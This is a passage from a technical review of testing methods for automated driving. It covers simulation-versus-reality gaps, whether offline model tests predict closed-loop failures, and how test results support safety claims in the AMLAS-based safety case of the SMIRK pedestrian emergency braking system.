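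The camera images differed more. On a common similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. That difference also results partly from how the images are made, because most of a mixed-reality image is a real photograph.

The experiment used a model car at walking pace, stationary obstacles and a fairly plain simulator, so it can't show how large these errors would be for a full-size car. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect industrial simulators to have similar problems of a different size. The experiment shows that the direction of the error depends on where the training data came from. Their end-to-end network learned from real photographs and failed on simulated images. SMIRK's detector learned from images made by the same simulator later used to test it. Its system tests include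 none of the change in appearance that a real road would bring, so false confidence is the more likely error.

They recommend software-only simulation for early and broad testing, vehicle-in-the-loop for vehicle control, and mixed reality for perception. Mixed reality is particularly attractive for testing an emergency brake because the car, camera and road can be real while the pedestrian is virtual.

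### What researchers compare with reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviews 235 studies published since 2018, selected from 4,195 publications. It divides each experiment into six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's position, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its driving software. Any of these can be real or simulated. Common labels don't specify which parts are real, so two experiments described as "vehicle-in-the-loop" may differ in which parts they simulate.

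Of the 235 studies in the review, 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, for instance by making simulated images look more like photographs or by copying traffic from recorded drives. Far fewer trace the gap's effects. The review sorts measures into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measures from more than one group, and three use all four.

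A visible difference between simulation and reality may have no effect on a test. If the simulated grass beside SMIRK's road is too green, for example, the colour may well not affect the detector, and every verdict would stay the same. But a difference that doesn't show in the images can change the verdict. If real brakes respond a little later than simulated ones, the car travels further and may hit someone it avoided in simulation.

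The review therefore proposes running the same scenarios in simulation and on a physical vehicle and counting all four outcomes: pass in both, fail in both, pass only in simulation, and pass only on the vehicle. A single agreement percentage doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement. If the results agree in 90 of 100 scenarios, the other ten could all be false alarms, which waste time, or all be collisions that the simulator missed. The review also suggests reporting scenarios close to the pass limit separately, since small differences are most likely to change the verdict there. These counts don't show whether errors found by testing the model alone predict failures of the driving car.

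### How the industry uses these tests

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe the usual industrial sequence as simulation first, followed by real vehicles on closed tracks and finally on public roads. Real driving can't carry the burden alone. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 150 million kilometres. If an automated car were exactly as dangerous, the probability of driving $n$ kilometres without a death would be about

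$$e^{-n/150{,}000{,}000}$$

If a car had the same rate of fatal crashes as human drivers, its chance of driving roughly 450 million kilometres without a death would be 5%. A company would therefore have to drive that far without a death to be 95% confident that its car is no worse than a human driver, and it might have to start again if it changed the software.

Regulators and safety raters accept simulation only under conditions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reports that guidelines from the United Nations' vehicle regulators recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about scenarios beyond those compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, has a virtual-testing protocol that combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests but lets manufacturers assume idealised perception. That assumption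 is reasonable for judging how a car brakes and steers, but it would have hidden all of the modular system's failures in the model-car experiment.

A company that wants to use the research faces practical obstacles. Of the 235 studies in the review, 188 report no public code, data or tools. The available tools can be awkward to combine. Sorokin and colleagues needed two computers because BeamNG doesn't run on Linux and Udacity wouldn't run on their Windows machine. Their experiments tested software that only had to follow an empty road, and took about 1,395 hours.

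Companies reveal little about their own tests, partly because of liability. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest they were responsible for the system, even though SMIRK brakes only for people in a simulation. They write that legal discussions can stop a research project completely. They could publish SMIRK's tests only after removing most traces of which partner had done what.

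## Whether model test results predict system failures

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that scoring a detector on stored data took about four minutes, while driving it through a set of simulated routes took three days. Because offline testing is so much faster, developers do much of their testing that way and assume that a model that does well will behave safely in the car. Researchers have found plenty of cases where the car failed although the model scored well, and plenty where it drove safely although the model made many errors.

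### Three steering networks and 90 drives

The best-known early evidence comes from Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks from the Udacity competition that turn camera images directly into steering angles. They used pairwise testing to generate 90 scenarios in a commercial simulator, varying 32 features of the road, weather and surroundings.

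In the offline test, each network saw images from a drive that it didn't control. The researchers averaged the difference between its steering angle $\hat{\theta}_i$ and the correct angle $\theta_i$ over all $n$ images:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i|$$

A network passed if its mean absolute error was below 2.5°. In the online test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

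| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline but failed online because the car strayed too far from the lane centre. The other two were close to both limits, and the car probably passed online only because the road was short. An offline failure was therefore a reliable warning, since 74 of 76 also failed online, but an offline pass was little evidence that the network would pass online, since 150 of 194 failed there.

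These figures depend on how hard the drives were. The networks were trained on real video, and the scenarios included rain, snow and fog, which were absent from the video used to test them. The cars failed in 83% of the drives, so always predicting failure would have been far more accurate than the offline test, which matched the online result in 44% of cases. For a network that usually drives well, most offline passes would be followed by online passes because failures are rare.

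Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which offline testing would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted agreement between offline and online results with a probability above 71%. Some rules predicted disagreement much more reliably. For example, the two results for the Autumn network disagreed about 95% of the time on curved roads. But the rules differed between networks, so a team would have to run many online tests before it knew which ones it could skip.

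### How small errors add up

Ul Haq and colleagues explain the optimism of offline testing by the accumulation of errors. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at speed $v$, and the network turns the front wheels slightly too far to the right, by a constant angle $\delta$ in radians. If $L$ is the distance between the axles, the car's sideways drift after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$y(t) = \frac{v^2\,\delta\,t^2}{2L}$$

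A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with axles 2.7 metres apart and a constant steering error of 0.5°, is 0.16 metres off centre after one second, 0.65 metres after two and 1.45 metres after three. The offline test records an error of 0.5° on every image, a fifth of the permitted 2.5°, because its images all come from a car that stayed in its lane. In one real case where the offline test and the driving result disagreed, the network's error was below 1° on every image, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

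Errors don't always accumulate, though. If the network steers 0.5° too far to the right on one image and 0.5° too far to the left on the next, the mean absolute error is the same as if both errors were to the right, but the car barely moves sideways. A network with a constant 0.5° error to one side may also correct itself. If it steers back by 1° for every metre that the car is off centre, and straightens up in time, the car settles half a metre from the centre. An offline test on images from the middle of the lane can't distinguish this network from one that never steers back.

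Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, had already found that two models with identical prediction errors could differ greatly in how well they drove. The team improved the match between offline and online results by using better validation data and better measures. For example, they added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right, which show roughly what a car sees when it has turned off course.

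The 2.5° limit in the later study is also questionable. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it to match a drift of one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This is correct for a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5° to the lane. But if the front wheels are 2.5° off throughout, the car keeps turning and drifts about 4 metres. A limit that matched one metre of drift would be about 0.6°, and all three networks would have failed it even on Udacity's real test images, where their mean errors were between 0.85° and 1.4°. The researchers report that halving the limit would not have changed their conclusions. No limit would solve the underlying problem, which is that the mean absolute error does not reflect the direction of the errors or how long they last.

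### A replication that disagreed

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated an earlier version of the experiment, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), and did not confirm the disagreement.

They objected mainly that the original took its correct steering angles from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the network and so received different images, and that averaging the error over the whole drive can hide a short series of large errors. For example, a network that is off by 0.5° for 57 seconds and by 10° for the last three has a mean error of just under 1°.

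Stocco and colleagues trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track, and for a simulated copy of both. To make the cars fail, they disturbed the camera images in 18 ways, such as by adding noise, blur or fog. They scored the models only on the three seconds before the car left the track. For each image in this window, they used the steering angle of the most similar training image as the correct one.

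In simulation, the two levels now agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% and 86%, respectively. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over the whole drive, as in the original, the offline test again missed many failures in simulation. Their table shows 11 of 18 missed for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur, but the percentages in their text correspond to 18 and 8.

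This is good evidence that a network's errors often become large shortly before a failure, but much weaker evidence that an offline test would have predicted the failure, because a tester can pick out the last three seconds only after the car has left the track. The images in that window also come from a drive in which the network was steering, so this was not strictly offline testing. The contrast was unusually clear because the failing drives had disturbed images, while the 18 normal scenarios for each car came from a single undisturbed lap.

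On the physical car, the offline test also produced some false alarms. In one case, the network began a left turn a few frames before the human driver did, which counted as a large error although the car drove safely. This is less of a problem for a pedestrian detector, because a pedestrian has only one correct location, while a car can take a bend in many acceptable ways.

### Perception errors that cause no crash

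In the steering experiments, the network's output controlled the wheels directly. Most automated cars have other software in between, and *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied how well that software handles errors. The study used Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction of where other road users will go, planning and control.

They selected 100 simulated scenarios that Pylot had completed normally, then ran each one three times with random changes to one module's output. For perception, they enlarged, shrank or shifted each bounding box. The paper reports average system failure rates of about 3%, 6% and 19% for changes of up to 10%, 20% and 50%. The 6% figure seems to be an error, because the three repetitions gave 3%, 1% and 9%, which average about 4%. For changes of up to 50%, the repetitions ranged from 9% to 29%.

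A test of the model alone would count many of these boxes as errors. For example, SMIRK's testers would count a box shifted sideways by half its width as both a false positive and a miss. Yet about four in five runs with changes of up to this size ended without a failure.

Pylot was more sensitive to errors in later modules. Shifting the predicted positions of other road users by up to a metre caused failures in 45% of runs, and shifting the car's own planned path by up to half a metre caused failures in 31%. But the sizes of the changes aren't comparable between modules, so these figures don't establish which module matters most.

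The experiment also left out the perception errors that matter most for an emergency brake. Wang, Cheng and colleagues changed the size and position of boxes but never removed a real object or added a false one. A system that tolerates a badly fitting box around a pedestrian may still hit a pedestrian it fails to detect. If random changes vary from frame to frame, they also partly cancel out, which makes them milder than a lasting error. In one collision the study describes, Pylot located other cars too far to the left, calculated that there was enough room and kept accelerating.

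### How later modules mask errors

Many perception errors involve objects that don't affect the car's path. If the detector misses a distant vehicle that is driving away, the planner still chooses the same path. Even when the object does matter, the planner may have time to recover. Kaul and colleagues point out that re-planning can compensate for perception errors in a closed loop, whereas an offline test doesn't show which errors would have caused a dangerous reaction.

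Filters mask errors too, but they can also make them worse. In the system that Schreier and colleagues tested, the planner receives an object only after the software has tracked it for four consecutive frames, so a false detection that lasts three frames has no effect. But suppose the tracker drops an object as soon as the detector misses it, and the detector misses a pedestrian in every fourth frame. The detector's recall is 75%, but the planner never receives the pedestrian's position. A detector that misses her in the first 10 of 40 frames and finds her in the other 30 also has 75% recall, but the planner receives her position at frame 14.

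SMIRK has no such filter and brakes fully on the first detection that its safety cage accepts. A missed frame therefore delays braking by only a tenth of a second, but a single false detection can cause ghost braking if it passes the cage.

### What the findings mean for a perception module

Ul Haq and colleagues found that the average model error had been small in two thirds of the car failures they studied. Wang, Cheng and colleagues studied errors in a module's output and found that most caused no failure. Both results could be true of the same car, because the first is a share of failures and the second is a share of errors.

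The studies also differ in three ways that affect their results. The steering networks controlled the wheels directly, whereas Pylot's perception module passes its output to three other modules. A steering error can push the car in the same direction for seconds, whereas random changes to a bounding box vary in direction. The steering study counted a departure of one metre from the lane centre as a failure, while *MoDitector* counts collisions, which are much rarer.

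The most important question for a perception module is whether its errors affect later sensor input. Ul Haq and colleagues make an exception for systems that only warn the driver. Offline testing should be sufficient for these systems because their output never moves the car, so their errors don't accumulate. SMIRK is almost such a system until it first brakes, so its errors before then can only add to the delay before braking.

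Offline tests should therefore predict more about SMIRK than about a steering network, if they use whole sequences and measure how late the first accepted detection comes. A team could run the detector and the safety cage on a recorded approach and calculate whether enough distance remained to brake. But this test would not have predicted SMIRK's two collisions, since perception worked in both. If a perception module feeds a planner that constantly adjusts speed and direction, its errors do change the later images, so recordings are less useful.

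In both cases, a team needs to know how the rest of the system reacts to the errors that its own detector makes. Random changes to boxes are a crude substitute for those errors. The team would learn more by taking the detector's actual misses from the model test, including long runs of missed frames, reproducing them in simulated drives and counting the collisions.

### Better scores and better driving

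An offline test may help choose the better of two models even if it can't predict whether a particular car will crash. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 lidar-based detectors (eight designs, each at two stages of training) in the same driving system. Over 36 simulated routes with dense traffic, the correlation between average precision and the number of collisions was 0.90, ignoring the sign. It rose to 0.955 when they gave nearby objects more weight. Liao and colleagues similarly found that a detection score that includes their safety-oriented measure correlates strongly with the collision rate in simulated driving.

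This is the most encouraging result for offline tests of perception, but the set-up made a strong correlation more likely. Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores on recordings of the same drives in which they counted the collisions, so each detector was scored on situations that arose while it was in use. Scores on a separate data set might predict collisions less well. All 16 detectors also worked with the same planner. Even a strong correlation only helps to rank detectors, since the best of them may still cause too many collisions.

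Results for planning models are more mixed. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from an offline benchmark with those from a simulator that reacts to the car. The distance between a model's planned path and the recorded one hardly predicted its driving score in the simulator, with a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven models. A newer offline score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score over eight models.

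That second figure is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because the driving score rewards finishing the route and penalises slow driving. Of the reported parts of the offline score, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and avoiding collisions had the lowest, at 0.45. SafeDrive had the best offline collision score of the eight models but came fifth in the simulator, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too cautiously. A carmaker that wants to predict collisions would need to compare offline results with collisions rather than with the driving score.

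Offline collision scores can be misleading even for comparing versions of the same model. *iPad* (2025) reports tests of its planning model at 20 stages of training, in which better offline collision scores went with worse driving in the simulator. The developers suspect that this is because other road users in a recording don't react to the car. If the model pulls out in front of a recorded vehicle, that vehicle drives straight on, although a real driver might have braked. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that real recordings contain hardly any sudden pedestrian crossings or near-collisions, so offline tests rarely show how a model handles them.

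### Tracing a failure to one module

*MoDitector* measures the errors of each module separately, to help developers find which one to repair when a simulated car crashes. For perception, it compares the bounding boxes from Pylot, the driving system under test, with the true ones, giving nearer objects more weight. For prediction, it first shifts the true paths by the perception error, so that errors in the positions the module received aren't counted as prediction errors. For planning, it checks whether the planned path hits any of the predicted positions, and for control, it checks whether the car followed the plan. It attributes a collision to a module only if that module alone exceeded its error limit in the last half second before the crash.

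To check these verdicts, Wang, Cheng and colleagues reran the collisions, replacing the blamed module's output with correct output. Lambertenghi and colleagues used the same method on the model car. The replacement prevented 89.2% of the collisions blamed on perception, 89.3% of those blamed on prediction, and 100% of those blamed on planning and control. For planning and control, however, the "correct" output was immediate braking, which would prevent many collisions whatever their cause.

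The half-second window is a serious weakness for judging perception. If a detector misses a pedestrian until one second before impact and then detects her, it makes no error in the last half second, so the tool would not attribute the collision to the detector. The formula for the perception error also averages over detected objects, so as written it leaves out a pedestrian who is never detected.

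Many collisions have no single cause. In the collisions found with two older test generators, several modules had usually produced errors before the crash, and the tool could attribute only 126 of 363 collisions to a single module. For the rest, replacing the output of one module at a time might show that correcting any one of several modules would have prevented the crash.

Developers also have to decide which collisions the system could have avoided. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of perception methods in simulated driving, leaves out side and rear impacts. It also leaves out collisions in which the need to brake arose less than

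$$\frac{v}{6} + 0.4$$

seconds before contact, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. By this rule, neither of SMIRK's collisions was preventable, although one of the cars had enough room to stop. The preventable collisions that remained were rare, between two and eight in 465 runs for each method. Such small differences could be chance, and the paper itself treats the experiment as a study of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

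Once developers have found a failure, they can reproduce it with a faster test. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages between modules during a simulated drive and uses them to rebuild the planner's inputs. Tests of the planner alone then reproduced the same 658 collision failures as the full drives in 44% to 78% less time. A perception team could do something similar by adding the camera images from every failed drive to its model tests. This would help detect old failures that return, but not new ones.

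### Forecasting failures

Some tools look for warning signs before a failure occurs. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, as SMIRK's safety cage does, and treats unfamiliar camera images as a warning that the driving model may soon fail. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) describes Foresee, which uses the positions, speeds and turning rates of vehicles to find near misses in a simulated drive that ended without a collision. It then reruns a short stretch around each near miss with a slight change to a nearby road user.

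In more than 34,000 simulations, Foresee exposed 38% more failures than the same procedure guided by SelfOracle, and 129% more than one that picked moments at random. It was also 1.4 times as fast as SelfOracle. A near miss therefore seems to be a better guide to where to test next than an unfamiliar image. SMIRK's experience with the road worker is consistent with this, since its autoencoder flagged him as unfamiliar thousands of times when the detector had located him correctly.

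Foresee has the advantage that the simulator supplies the true position of everyone on the road. In a real car, these positions would have to come from the perception module, so the forecast would leave out any pedestrian the detector missed.

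## Which test result supports which safety claim

Results at one test level only sometimes predict results at the next, so a developer can't conclude that a system is safe just because its tests pass. Someone has to work out which safety claim each result supports. A safety case sets out this reasoning, and SMIRK's is public down to the individual requirements.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

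A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false, for example that SMIRK misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. *Evidence* is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report. The *argument* connects the two, usually by dividing a claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The *context* specifies what the claim refers to, such as a particular model, data set and ODD. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the Goal Structuring Notation, the usual way to draw such a structure. It has a different shape for each of these parts, and also for justifications and for assumptions, which the safety case relies on without proving.

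A small part of SMIRK's argument looks like this in words:

- **Claim:** The component misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- **Context:** SMIRK's ODD, the released model and the verification data.
- **Argument:** Testing is a suitable way to check the claim, because methods of mathematical proof are less mature for a network this complex.
- **Sub-claim 1:** The measured miss rate is within the limit. *Evidence:* the verification results.
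- **Sub-claim 2:** The verification data are good enough to check what the requirement was meant to ensure. *Evidence:* the verification log.
- **Sub-claim 3:** The test platform is representative of the one on which the system will run. *Evidence:* the verification log.
- **Sub-claim 4:** The testers worked independently of the developers. *Evidence:* the verification log.

The miss rate supports only the first sub-claim. If the verification data contained nobody closer than 40 metres, the measured rate could be correct even though the second sub-claim was false. The claim also no longer applies once the developers retrain the detector, because the claim's context names the released model.

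### What the six stages of AMLAS produce

SMIRK's developers took the structure of their argument from AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists 34 artefacts (documents, data sets and other products of the work), labelled [A] to [HH]. Twelve are the argument templates and written arguments for the six stages. The table shows the most important of the others.

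| Stage | What the developers do | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet | Allocated safety requirements [E] |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements and check the translation | Machine-learning safety requirements [H], their validation results [J] |
| 3. Data | Specify, generate and check the data | Data requirements [L] and their justification [M], three data sets [N], [O] and [P], generation log [Q], data validation results [S] |
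| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Model [V], development log [U], internal test results [X] |
| 5. Verification | Check the chosen model independently | Verification results [Z], verification log [AA] |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system, test it there and plan for its errors | Integration testing results [FF], erroneous behaviour log [DD] |

Developers may have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that a model fails in bright sunlight, they may have to collect more data or reconsider a requirement.

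Stage 2 must produce at least *performance* requirements, which set quantities such as the miss rate, and *robustness* requirements, which list the variations under which the model must still perform, such as different lighting. Stage 5 must check every safety requirement at least once, by testing, mathematical proof or both. A proof can guarantee that small changes to an image never change the network's answer, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06 is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain. Paterson and colleagues add that many networks in industrial use are too large for current proof methods.

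The two publications differ on whether verification data must be balanced and complete. Hawkins and colleagues require all three data sets to meet the data requirements, including those on balance and completeness. Paterson and colleagues write that verification data does not need to be balanced or complete and will tend to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. However, their diagram still includes the claim that all three sets have all four data properties.

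The newer advice is better for finding faults, but the measured miss rate may no longer match the miss rate on the road. Suppose a detector misses 20% of distant children and 1% of everyone else. If distant children make up half of the verification images, the measured miss rate is 10.5%. If they make up 2% of the pedestrians on the road, the true rate is about 1.4%. A team that follows this advice should set limits for each group separately, or weight the groups by how often they occur in use.

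AMLAS covers only the learned component. The same York programme published a second method, SACE, for the whole system. SACE has eight stages, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation says it "sits above" AMLAS.

### Tracing one requirement from hazard to test

A *trace* is a chain of references from a hazard to the tests that address it. The table traces the hazard of a missed pedestrian through SMIRK's documents.

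| Step | What SMIRK's documents state | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to brake for a person | [E] |
| System requirement | Start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | [A] |
| Component requirement | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below 4 seconds | [H] |
| Measurable limit | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | [H] |
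| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian found in the ODD | [L] |
| Data test | Check which pedestrians the images contain | [S] |
| Model test | Count the misses within 50 metres, in total and by group | [X], [Z] |
| System test | Drive at a pedestrian and check that SMIRK brakes | [FF] |

The words "if and only if" in the system requirement lead to two component requirements. The "if" part gives the one in the table, and the "only if" part requires the component to reject false positives that don't resemble the training data. This second requirement is narrower than the hazard of ghost braking, because its wording doesn't cover objects that do resemble the training data, such as a shop-window dummy.

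No test checks the system requirement directly. Borg and colleagues consider it verified once the requirements below it have passed their tests. This inference is valid only if those lower requirements together cover everything in the system requirement.

The weakest step in the trace is the choice of the 7% limit. This limit complements another SMIRK requirement, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, and Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in AMLAS. They checked that it was workable for SMIRK in a feasibility study and later in system tests, but they didn't derive it from a tolerable number of accidents.

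Paterson and colleagues explain how to do this for a stop-sign detector. The developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful human driver. They estimate how many signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Then they work out how many images of each sign the camera will take and in how many of those the detector has to find the sign.

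Suppose that the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one of them, or 0.5%. It takes ten images of each sign and needs to recognise the sign in at least three. If errors in different images are independent, the chance of missing a sign is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{10}{i}p^i(1-p)^{10-i}$$

where $p$ is the share of images in which the detector finds the sign. At $p = 0.65$ this is 0.48%, so a mediocre detector would do. But a branch that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. If the ten images always succeed or fail together, the detector needs $p = 0.995$. The right limit therefore depends on how errors cluster in time, which a test on single images doesn't measure.

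Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find stop signs in 95% of images within 80 metres, but do not give the figures behind this target. They also require false stop signs in less than 1% of images, and positions within 1.2 metres of the true one. They then combine all three requirements into a single limit, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This makes it harder to trace a test result to each requirement, because a detector could reach 0.90 and still miss more than 5% of the signs at the threshold in use. Paterson and colleagues do require developers to justify the limit by showing that it ensures the three original requirements, but SMIRK's separate counts at a fixed threshold are easier to check.

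Borg and colleagues also published a table that marks which data requirements contribute to which safety requirements. The table is most useful when a data test fails. If the test finds that a type of pedestrian is missing, for example, engineers can look up which safety requirements this affects. However, the table links the limit on misses only to the data requirement on types of pedestrian. Misses within 50 metres also depend on having enough images of people at short range and of people who are partly visible.

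The table also has no column for the requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples. It links the requirement on rejecting false positives to gender and age balance instead, although SMIRK's detector couldn't tell people from basic shapes until the developers added images of a cylinder.

### The claim behind each test level

For each test level, the next table lists the claim that a good result supports, the AMLAS artefact that contains the result, and what remains unsupported.

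| Test level | Claim supported | AMLAS artefact | Left unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | The images and labels meet the data requirements | Data validation results [S] | That a model trained on them works, or that the data requirements were the right ones |
| Model, tested by its developers | The chosen model meets the safety requirements on images not used to train it | Internal test results [X] | That it does so on images that never influenced the developers' decisions |
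| Model, tested independently | Each safety requirement holds on data hidden from the developers | Verification results [Z] | That the car brakes in time, or that the model copes with conditions absent from the data |
| Unit | A piece of ordinary code does what it should | None of its own | That the pieces work together |
| Integration of detector and safety cage | The two networks together stay within the limits on misses and false positives | None of its own; SMIRK reports it with [X] and [Z] | That the radar, the rules and the brakes work with them |
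| System | The safety requirements still hold in the car, in the listed scenarios | Integration testing results [FF] | Other scenarios, and real roads where they differ from the simulator |
| Acceptance | The product meets the customer's needs | None; SMIRK has no customer | Safety in situations that the customer didn't try |
| Findings from several levels | The developers know how the component fails, and the system tolerates those failures | Erroneous behaviour log [DD] | Failures that no test has revealed |

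The verification results [Z] and the integration testing results [FF] directly support claims that safety requirements hold. The data validation results [S] and the internal test results [X] mainly give a reader reasons to trust the data and the way the developers built the model, so excellent internal test results can't make up for a failed verification. Hawkins and colleagues attach these two kinds of results to the main argument at *assurance claim points*, places where a reader might ask why something deserves confidence.

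AMLAS requires independence from the developers only in stage 5, model verification. In SMIRK, engineers from Infotiv ran that verification, but the paper's first three authors met online to decide whether the simulated drives had shown that the component meets its two main requirements. They worked for the model's developers, Semcon and the Swedish research institute RISE. The data in [FF] may be as reliable as those in [Z], but nobody independent of the developers made that judgement.

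### Where SMIRK's tests and the artefacts don't match

The SMIRK safety case reports its system tests as "integration" results because Hawkins and colleagues use that term for running the complete system through operational scenarios. Paterson and colleagues add to the confusion by placing system-level testing outside the scope of AMLAS.

None of the 34 artefacts is dedicated to the unit tests. One reason is that AMLAS defines a machine-learning component as a model running on its intended computer, and leaves ordinary software to other standards. SMIRK's developers defined the component more broadly, to include three of SMIRK's five pieces of Python code, but the safety argument never refers to the unit tests for that code. Adding a document for these tests would easily fix this.

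In SMIRK's diagram, the evidence for the ghost-braking claim, that the component rejects false positives, is the design of the safety cage, which doesn't show that the cage works. Test results that could support the claim are in [Z] and [FF], but they appear in other parts of the argument, so the reader has to connect them to the claim.

The erroneous behaviour log [DD] lists predicted errors, which the developers compile from the tests to decide how the system should respond. SMIRK's log describes trouble with partly visible pedestrians and distant children. It also records that the safety cage's autoencoder can't reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person at close range, probably because most training images show people farther away. The developers compared several cut-off distances and switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres. Within that distance, only the hand-written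 rules can stop a false detection from triggering the brakes.

The log omits the autoencoder's thousands of rejections of the road worker, which were in the verification results. AMLAS also requires entries for faulty inputs, such as a late radar signal, but the log has none. These omissions matter because the last part of the argument is that SMIRK responds acceptably to the errors in the log.

Hawkins and colleagues give an example of such a response: a system can ignore a missing detection that lasts only a few frames, because a pedestrian doesn't vanish from a road. SMIRK responds to a rejected detection by leaving the braking to the driver. That is reasonable for a traffic cone, but for a person it is the hazard that the log should help prevent.

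### Claims that need other evidence

Testing a component against its requirements can't show that those requirements are the right ones. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking them through expert reviews or simulations. A simulation can replace the real component with an artificial one that only just meets the requirements, to see whether the system is safe. For SMIRK, this could be a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians. If the simulated car hit people, the 7% limit would be too lenient.

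SMIRK's developers reviewed its requirements using a formal procedure called a Fagan inspection. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately, each from an assigned perspective, then met two weeks later to compare the problems they had found. The inspection led to two new requirements, that SMIRK recognise pedestrians of any size and that it recognise them regardless of appearance.

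The developers also used the overlap between the reviewers' lists to estimate how many problems remained unfound. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two have found 14 of them, so about six remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Since obvious problems tend to be on everyone's list, the true total is probably higher.

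AMLAS also requires an argument that the component will continue to meet its safety requirements in use, which means monitoring the assumptions made during development. For example, if the developers assumed daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets dark. Tests before release cannot establish how the component behaves in use, and SMIRK has never been in use.

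### The pedestrian-crossing case

Many of SMIRK's requirements come from an earlier example, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020). Some of the same York researchers later wrote the AMLAS guidance, which uses a crossing as one of its main examples. The table compares the requirements in that guidance with SMIRK's.

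| | Pedestrian crossing | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Place | On or close to a crossing | Anywhere on a country road |
| When the component must react | 50 metres from the crossing | Time to collision below 4 seconds |
| Accuracy | At least 93% | At least 93% within 80 metres |
| Position error | At most 5 pixels | At most 50 centimetres |
| Pose | Any | Upright only |
| Lighting | The range expected in operation | Clear daytime weather, sun overhead |

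The accuracy figure is the same, but it applies to a different task. The position limits differ more than they seem to, because one is in pixels and SMIRK's is in centimetres. With SMIRK's camera, 5 pixels are about 44 centimetres at a distance of 80 metres but only 5.5 centimetres at 10 metres. At 10 metres, SMIRK's limit allows an error of about 45 pixels, roughly the width of a person. Centimetres are more useful for deciding whether someone is in the car's path, but pixels are easier to measure on a photograph when the distance is unknown.

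SMIRK's developers, Borg and colleagues, also made the data requirements more precise. The earlier requirements asked for a "sufficient" range of examples, and they deliberately dropped that word. They also added requirements on walking speed and viewing angle, and limits on misses and false positives. An automatic check can test the more specific requirements, such as the one on distances.

The type of test a requirement needs depends on what the requirement applies to. For example, Hawkins and colleagues list the rule that bounding boxes may be at most 10% too large as a safety requirement on the model, which calls for a model test. In SMIRK the rule applies only to the labels, so a data test is enough.

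SMIRK did not apply the rule to the detector, so a detector could pass all of SMIRK's model tests and still break the rule as the AMLAS example presents it. A box that is 10% too large in both dimensions has an intersection over union of 1/1.1², or 0.83. SMIRK counts a box as correct at an intersection over union of 0.5 or more, which allows it to be about 41% too large in both dimensions.

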